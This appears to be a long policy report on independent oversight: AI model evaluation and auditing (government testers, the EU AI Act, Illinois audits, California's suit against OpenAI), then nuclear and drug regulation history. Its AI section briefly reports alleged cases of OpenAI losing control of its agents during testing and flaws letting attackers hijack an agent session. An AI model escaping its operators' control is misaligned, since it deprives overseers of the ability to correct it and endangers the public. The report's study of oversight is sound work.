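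However, a failure in the field may be the catastrophe the review was supposed to prevent. Restaurant inspectors who miss a dirty kitchen soon hear about it, but a verifier could approve unsafe models for years before anything went wrong. Meanwhile, it could win clients from stricter competitors. To catch such mistakes sooner, a regulator would have to repeat some of the verifier's work. Fathom acknowledges a related gap in the bill and wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

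### When the state does the testing

Government testers can remove the need for a private reviewer. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ researchers who test models from several companies. The researchers' salaries do not depend on those companies. They can also draw on government information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor would rarely be allowed to see.

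In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company said an attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of a user's session, and it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws that a company has missed.

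However, neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies that had welcomed government testing at a summit five months earlier had not given the British institute access before release. Access later improved, but it still depends on agreements that a company could decline to renew. A state tester can therefore lack the power to compel access, which is why people want the state involved. President Trump's June 2026 order on examining advanced models is also voluntary, and Mondaq notes that it leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

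The EU AI Act lets the European Commission test AI models and compel developers to cooperate. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses, even if no one has proved that the model is dangerous. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

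The EU's code of practice adds private reviewers to this arrangement. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. They also send a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and can face an evaluation.

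### California's suit against OpenAI

California offers an early example of what a public authority can obtain from an AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

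According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. If the claim is right, the state learned something important that neither publication nor private review had revealed. However, International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the allegations. It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as losing control.

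The suit is also evidence of how far a company can resist. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing CyberScoop. The state also alleges that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. If so, the state had obtained a number by subpoena but little of the evidence behind it. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to produce records and can question its staff under oath, which no private reviewer can do.

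OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

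Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The order to change practices could matter far more than these penalties. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the state might count misleading statements separately.

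The state brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. If a court accepts its argument that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, other companies could also face legal risk for reassuring blog posts, which would then deserve slightly more belief. But the complaint also draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, which may discourage companies from making such disclosures. A legal duty would require them to report these incidents anyway, which is an argument for a broader duty than the one in Illinois. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

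### Expertise, speed and politics

Opponents of compulsory review doubt that public authorities know enough to run it. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General will receive the reports. The agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the law, but it may still struggle to hire experts, because few people understand these models well and AI companies can pay them more. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. CBS News reports that Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. His answer is more plausible because the law mainly requires auditors to check compliance.

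Rules also take time to come into effect. The first Illinois audits can begin about eighteen months after the governor signed the law, whereas in 2026 OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. An annual audit could easily miss a model entirely. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", so he wants the law to license reviewers instead of prescribing their tests. The EU addresses the same problem by putting the details in a code that it can revise without amending the Act.

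Political control is harder to prevent by design. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American institute, now CAISI, and gave it a mission emphasising innovation and national competitiveness. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and easier to hijack than American ones, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American leadership. The findings may well be correct, but a sceptical reader would still want to know whether the institute would publish an equally harsh report on an American company, and how the administration would react if it did.

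States have interests too. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which suggests that the state's dependence on the industry has not kept him from acting against it. But he is an elected politician, and his statements about OpenAI's "internal culture" are one side's case in a lawsuit, so they deserve some of the caution that readers apply to OpenAI's own account.

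State and federal regulation may also conflict. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). A month earlier, members of Congress had released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have required audits of leading developers twice a year but frozen state laws on AI development for three years. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

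Illinois prepared for a possible federal law by allowing companies to follow it instead of the state law, if its audits are at least roughly as strict. This spares companies from two similar audits, but Congress could still override state law with a weaker requirement, or with none. If it did so before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement would end before anyone had seen a report.

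## Nuclear power: did independent regulation and peer review restore trust?

From 1954 a US federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor owners also set up a private body to inspect one another's plants. About fifty years of evidence now show that public opinion of the plants did not rise and fall with how safely they ran.

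### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The AEC often overruled reactor makers and electricity companies. But as J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* explains, the agency's duty to promote nuclear power inclined it to sympathize with their concerns. The congressional committee that oversaw the agency also constantly pressed it to get more reactors built.

In a 1957 report for the AEC, known as WASH-740, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its cooling water and its main safety systems also failed. The AEC polled experts and described the probability of such an accident as "exceedingly low". In 1964 the congressional committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown since 1957, and the new worst case was 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to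 the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

The AEC then tried to show that such an accident was very unlikely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts. A contractor with little operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, so a country with 1,000 reactors might have two a year. The other estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. AEC staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency withheld them along with the update. It refused requests from anti-nuclear groups and a senator, and released the update in 1973 only after a lawyer threatened to sue.

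The AEC had a reasonable argument for withholding the figures, since a death toll can mislead people who don't know how likely the accident is, but it could have published them with that warning. Anyone who learned in 1973 that the agency had withheld an alarming study for eight years had good reason to discount its next reassuring study.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after shutdown, enough to melt the fuel if the cooling water escapes. By the late 1960s reactors were so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water.

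In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The results showed that the AEC's methods for predicting how emergency cooling systems would perform were unreliable. They didn't prove that the real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

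The AEC tried to keep the results from the public while it looked for an answer, then issued interim safety rules in June 1971. But the news leaked, and in January 1972 the agency opened public hearings where critics could question witnesses under oath. The critics' technical representative, Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, had no training in nuclear technology but had learned enough to ask awkward questions. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor research, could not answer many of them. Shaw had forbidden researchers working on emergency cooling to discuss their experiments with the AEC's own regulatory staff.

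Several AEC scientists also testified at the hearings that they doubted the interim rules were strict enough. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had written to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

The hearings lasted 125 days and ended in July 1973. The AEC then lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required better computer models. Its staff expected that some plants would have to cut power by as much as 20 per cent. An official at Westinghouse, which built reactors, told Ford privately that the hearings were having a "good effect" on his company.

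Hostile questioning improved the rules but also damaged the AEC's reputation. Walker thinks the controversy contributed significantly to the agency's abolition. The AEC deserved much of this loss of trust, because the hearings revealed doubts among its own experts that it had not shared with the public.

### A new regulator with the old staff

By 1973 even the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Dixy Lee Ray, supported separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. President Gerald Ford signed a law separating them in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. Its first chairman, William Anders, promised that it would act as an umpire rather than a cheerleader, with "no pompons in our hands."

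But Anders had been an AEC commissioner, and nearly all of the NRC's roughly 2,000 staff came from the AEC's regulatory side. Daniel Ford had warned the Senate that the reform would leave the same people in charge. In January 1976 an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned and told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the Indian Point plant near New York would need luck to get through its lifetime without a major accident. The NRC investigated his complaints itself and concluded that its experts had considered his concerns and disagreed with them. That may have been true, but people who already doubted the NRC had little reason to accept its findings about its own conduct.

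Most Americans still supported nuclear power. In a Harris poll in August 1975, 63 per cent favoured building more plants and 19 per cent opposed it. A Gallup poll the following June found that 71 per cent thought it important to build more, but 40 per cent wanted existing plants to cut back until the government imposed stricter safety rules. Support for the technology was therefore a poor measure of trust in its regulation.

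### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC began a study to replace WASH-740. The AEC's credibility was already low, so it hired an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, known as WASH-1400, which was the first attempt to calculate the overall probability of a reactor accident from the ways individual parts could fail.

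Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with a system's failure and traces it back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. Analysts use the fault trees to estimate how often each system fails, then multiply the probabilities along each branch of the event tree.

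Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the core would melt this way once in 100,000 years. But if one pipe break in ten came from an earthquake that also disabled the cooling pumps, the core would melt about once in 9,000 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to underestimate.

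Although Rasmussen was an outsider, the AEC controlled important parts of the study. James Ramey, an influential commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, opposed estimating an accident's consequences. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. The commission approved the full study only in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had so far done little of the fault-tree work, gave it a rough estimate that a serious accident was a one-in-a-million event. A study that goes ahead because its sponsor expects a good answer is weaker evidence than one the sponsor would have funded and published whatever the expected result.

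Ramey also had the authors add a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones such as car and air travel, and that section became the basis of the executive summary. Wellock, the NRC's official historian, says the study's public relations possibilities attracted Ramey.

The results surprised even Rasmussen. The draft of August 1974 put the yearly chance of a core-melt accident at one in 17,000 for each reactor, almost 60 times the one-in-a-million figure. For the 65 plants running in early 1979, that would mean one accident about every 260 years rather than every 15,000 years. The biggest dangers were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

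None of this was prominent when the NRC, which had inherited the study, published the final version in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put a nearby resident's chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

### What the Lewis review upheld and rejected

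Congressman Morris Udall raised concerns that the executive summary was misleading, so in July 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. They included staff from national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute. Their chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, wrote that the NRC's commissioners had never tried to influence them.

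Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort. They judged its method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. However, one member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was very unlikely.

The reviewers had much less faith in the study's numbers. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures. The executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest of the study, understated both the possible harm and the uncertainty. Outsiders also struggled to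 follow the calculations, and the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft.

Lewis and colleagues also criticised the NRC because its research and rules gave too little attention to WASH-1400's most useful finding, that small leaks and human error were important dangers.

On 18 January 1979, Hendrie, by then the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a statement accepting the review's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the original study and check which past decisions had relied on the estimates.

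The NRC had let qualified critics examine its most reassuring document, then published their findings and corrected its position. This gave outsiders a reason to take its later technical claims more seriously, but the NRC also had to admit promoting a misleading summary for three years. A few days later, *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of the television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that some of the reassurance the government "had been peddling" was unfounded. Meanwhile, the agency told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400 as a whole, according to a record released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024). Both accounts were accurate, but the second was much less memorable, and bad news tends to affect trust more than good news.

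### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny report

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments and poor training led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and a large part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had warned about this combination of a small leak and human error.

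The NRC had also received a more specific warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also turned off emergency cooling pumps. One operator worked out the problem after 22 minutes. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, which designed both reactors, drafted a warning to plant owners, but the company never sent it. NRC investigators decided that the incident had no lessons for other plants. An inspector named James Creswell disagreed and eventually took his concerns to two of the commissioners. One commissioner asked for a staff report on 29 March 1979, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island.

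President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided choosing anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. In their chapter on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kemeny and his colleagues wrote that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency. They thought it had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The commission recommended restructuring the NRC because the agency lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively.

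Training at the plant had met the NRC's requirements, but Kemeny and his colleagues found those requirements "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. A compliance review before the accident would therefore have passed the training programme. Congress had made the NRC independent of the promoters of nuclear power, but independence did not ensure that it set good standards or noticed warnings.

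The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from a lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin. Although the agency paid for the inquiry and more than fifty NRC staff worked on it, Rogovin concluded that the NRC was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

Both inquiries also found that the radiation released would have a negligible effect or no measurable effect on public health, but this did not reassure local people much. In April 1979, 69 per cent approved of how the government had managed the accident, but by March 1980 only 32 per cent did. Walker attributes the decline partly to the criticism in the two reports and to the publication of transcripts showing how confused the commissioners had been during the crisis. In March 1980, about 500 people packed a fire hall near the plant to hear about a plan to release some radioactive gas gradually, at levels the NRC staff considered very low. Some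 shouted "liar" and "murderer" at the staff. The inquiries had given local people good reason to doubt the agency's competence, and many now also doubted its statements about radiation.

### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

Electricity company executives also responded quickly to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million and plans for 200 professional staff. They feared that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry, and they wanted to limit what they called the "intrusion of government" into how they managed their plants.

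The political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to reactor owners, who cannot protect their own businesses unless the least careful among them also runs a safe plant. This gives them a reason to be strict with one another that most industries lack.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff borrowed from other companies, who can recognise bad habits an outsider might miss. It spends about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and comparing what it finds with INPO's standards, which are meant to be more demanding than the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a private annual meeting, it shows the chief executives how all the plants have done. Rees called this "management by embarrassment", because a chief executive with a poor rating has to face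 the people whose companies he has put at risk.

Poor ratings can also cost owners money, because their mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Jack Devanney, in an essay on why INPO is more effective than the NRC, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that federal law makes the owners insure one another by requiring all of them to contribute to the compensation after a severe accident. Devanney is scathing about the NRC, but the financial incentive he describes doesn't depend on that opinion.

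INPO is not independent of the companies it inspects. They pay for it and elect its board, which consisted of twelve chief executives and two company presidents when INPO described its governance in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Each director has a reason to want the other companies inspected strictly, but also to keep bad results from the public.

INPO keeps its plant evaluations and ratings confidential, though NRC staff can read the evaluations. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold other INPO safety reports that a campaign group had requested, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. INPO argues, plausibly, that people speak more frankly when they know their words will stay private. But because the public can't see the ratings, a good one can't make a plant's safety claims more credible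 to them.

The NRC is much more open. It publishes its inspection findings and holds public meetings about individual plants. In 2026, it invited people in four states to question its inspectors about 17 reactors (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC to Brief Public on Annual Nuclear Plant Safety Across Four States*). The two organisations also work closely together, and jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), which describes American nuclear safety to other governments. A critic of the industry might see this as a sign that the regulator is still too close to it.

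### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Problems continued at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after INPO criticized it privately. In December 1984 INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

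In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators and shift supervisors at a Philadelphia Electric plant routinely slept on duty. It shut down the plant, which stayed closed for two years. INPO then told the board that the company's leadership had failed, and successfully pressed for the replacement of the chief executive and senior managers.

INPO had recognised that Peach Bottom was in trouble more than two years before the shutdown. But in Rees's account, the company's managers had resisted its private criticism for years, and INPO could not force them to act. It gained real influence only once the NRC had closed the plant and the failure was public. Rees concluded that the industry's self-regulation depended on a government regulator with the power to punish. People who lived nearby learned nothing from INPO's inspections while the plant was getting worse.

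It is unclear from this case whether the NRC could have done the job alone. It had legal powers and inspectors at the plant, but it didn't uncover the sleeping until 1987. INPO could also demand that a company change its leaders, which the NRC seldom attempted.

### Safer plants and changeable opinion

American reactors became much more reliable after Three Mile Island. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s. By 2010 the typical number was zero. Each automatic shutdown means something has gone wrong and puts demands on the safety systems, though it isn't an accident. Walker reports that safety-system failures and workers' exposure to radiation also fell substantially from the mid-1980s. The NRC's count of significant events, its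 term for the more serious incidents, eventually dropped almost to zero.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. It began work just as the NRC was tightening its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. INPO's inspections and the NRC's rules both covered every plant, so there is no group of uninspected reactors for comparison. New reactors also tend to have more faults, and the American ones were getting past that stage. Owners had also cancelled 28 unfinished plants by early 1985, some of them very badly built. INPO itself claims only part of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that most of it belongs to the people who run the plants.

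Economic changes also improved plants' performance. Plants produced 50 to 60 per cent of their potential output in the 1970s, about 70 per cent a decade later, and above 90 per cent by 2010. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling reactors to companies in competitive electricity markets had raised the reactors' performance by about 10 per cent, mainly by shortening and preventing shutdowns. INPO and the NRC weren't responsible for that part of the improvement.

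A good record of routine operation is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had provided the warning before Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurised water. NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. Kemeny's commission had found the same fault in the agency more than twenty years earlier.

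Public opinion did not improve as nuclear plants became safer. The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls in 1994 and found that in the early 1980s most Americans turned against building more plants. Opposition grew during the rest of that decade, while the plants were becoming more reliable. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 must have played a part, although no American regulator could have prevented it.

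Support recovered later, but unevenly. In Gallup's polls, 62 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. The safety of American plants didn't fall and rise in the same way. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less worried about energy in 2016. Concern about climate change and rising demand for electricity may explain some of the recovery since then. Gallup asked about nuclear energy rather than the NRC or INPO, so even the high figures don't show that people had come to trust either body. People seldom notice when a shutdown is avoided, and in Slovic's survey a year without problems did little to increase trust in the plant's managers.

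### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. From 2001 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials revealed his identity to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public. In August 2002 the safety agency announced that TEPCO might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases, many of them involving cracks in reactor parts. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were out of service for inspections and repairs, but the safety agency remained part of the economy ministry.

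On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, with the power to demand documents. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulators had not made the company act. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, who had come to serve its interests rather than the public's. TEPCO's staff knew more about the plants than the regulators did, and used that knowledge to delay new rules.

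In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), separate from the economy ministry. The NRA broadcasts most of its meetings and requires every reactor to meet stricter standards before restarting. In 2021 it stopped TEPCO from preparing to restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after finding serious security failures there, and the ban lasted more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active earthquake fault underneath. These refusals make the NRA's approvals more credible to outsiders, because they show that a company can fail.

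But the NRA still depends on evidence from the companies. In January 2026 another company, Chubu Electric, admitted that its staff might have selected earthquake data improperly for the NRA's review of the company's Hamaoka plant. The NRA had begun to investigate after an outside tip-off, much as its predecessor had learned about TEPCO's false records from Sugaoka.

For more than a decade after the disaster, most people in *Asahi Shimbun* polls opposed restarting reactors. In February 2023, 51 per cent were in favour and 42 per cent against, the first majority for restarting since 2011. The change probably had more to do with electricity prices than with trust in the regulator, because the NRA had already existed for ten years, while energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine the year before.

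The NRA approved the design of two Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors in 2017 and lifted its ban on TEPCO at the end of 2023. But in a survey that the local government published in October 2025, about 60 per cent of residents said the conditions for restarting the plant had not been met, and nearly 70 per cent were worried about TEPCO running it. TEPCO restarted one of the reactors three months later.

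## Medicines: did trial registration and data release restore trust?

People who live near an American nuclear plant can't read INPO's ratings of it, so the ratings could hardly have changed their opinion of the plant. Medicine provides a test of the opposite approach, public disclosure. Drug companies run many of the trials of their own products, and for decades they could largely choose which results to publish. Since 2004, journals, legislators, courts and regulators have forced them to make much of this evidence public. If secrecy was the main reason to doubt drug companies, their claims should now be more credible, and public trust should have begun to recover.

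### Study 329

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began testing its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. Researchers assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 at random to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo (a dummy pill). In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the results of the trial, known as Study 329, in a leading journal of child psychiatry. They called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company had produced every draft, and the drug company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents. Keller and his co-authors deny that the article was ghostwritten.

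In 2002 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, examined the same trial and called it a failure. That year American doctors wrote more than two million prescriptions for children and adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved the drug. GSK had claimed in its marketing that Study 329 showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" (Doshi 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). The regulator knew the trial had failed, but many of the doctors prescribing the drug evidently did not.

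New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, and the company settled for $2.5 million and a promise to make its trial data accessible. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a much wider set of civil and criminal charges. The charges included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about the drug, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

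Outsiders could now check the article against the evidence. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's internal report, data on each patient and about 77,000 pages of forms that doctors had filled in during it. They followed the protocol, the plan the company had written before it saw any results. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. Chance could easily explain the 1.6-point difference, which was also smaller than the 4 points the protocol had set as the minimum that would matter to patients.

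Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome named in the protocol. The favourable results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that the protocol didn't mention. According to GSK's report, its staff chose these outcomes about two months before they learned which patients had taken which pill. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for evidence of this but never received any.

They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among the patients on paroxetine. They had the original forms for 34 per cent of the patients, so they could correct misleading labels. For example, the company had recorded some suicidal behaviour as "mood lability", according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. Readers could not have found that error from the company's summary tables alone.

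The reanalysts were not neutral, as some had come together because they doubted the original article. They acknowledge that people might suspect them of bias, but this matters less than it would in a confidential review, because they followed the company's own protocol and made the data available for others to analyse. GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, but the article could have been wrong even if they believed it.

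The journal has still not retracted the article, which other papers have cited about 450 times. It first warned readers in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, and did not explain the concerns. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The lawyer has since sued again, asking only that the publisher attach a corrective notice before it sells the article, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*.

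### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in the United States in 1999, under the name Vioxx. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. In November 2000, a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that patients taking Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but that 17 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The paper suggested that naproxen might protect the heart.

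Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after Merck stopped counting heart attacks, though it went on counting stomach problems for another month. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, saying that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks in time to include them. The authors replied that they had kept to a cut-off date set in advance. The FDA knew of all 20 heart attacks and had published the figures in February 2001.

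Including the three cases would have made Vioxx look worse, but 17 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen was already alarming. The more important question was whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Answering it required comparing Vioxx with a placebo, however openly Merck reported the data from its trial against naproxen. Merck was running a placebo trial to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and it showed roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

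In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had served as experts for people suing Merck, examined the company's internal documents about its Vioxx trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease. They reported that by April 2001 Merck's own analyses had found significantly more deaths among patients on Vioxx than among those on placebo, and that the company hadn't promptly shared those analyses with the FDA. Merck disputed their account. If Psaty and Kronmal were right, what the FDA saw also depended on what Merck chose to analyse and send.

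### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Researchers couldn't tell from individual scandals how common selective publication was. They needed a full list of trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA had one because companies seeking drug approval must register every trial they intend to use and say in advance how they will analyse the results.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared what journal articles reported about antidepressant trials with what the FDA had concluded. It used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the companies about trials for which they found none.

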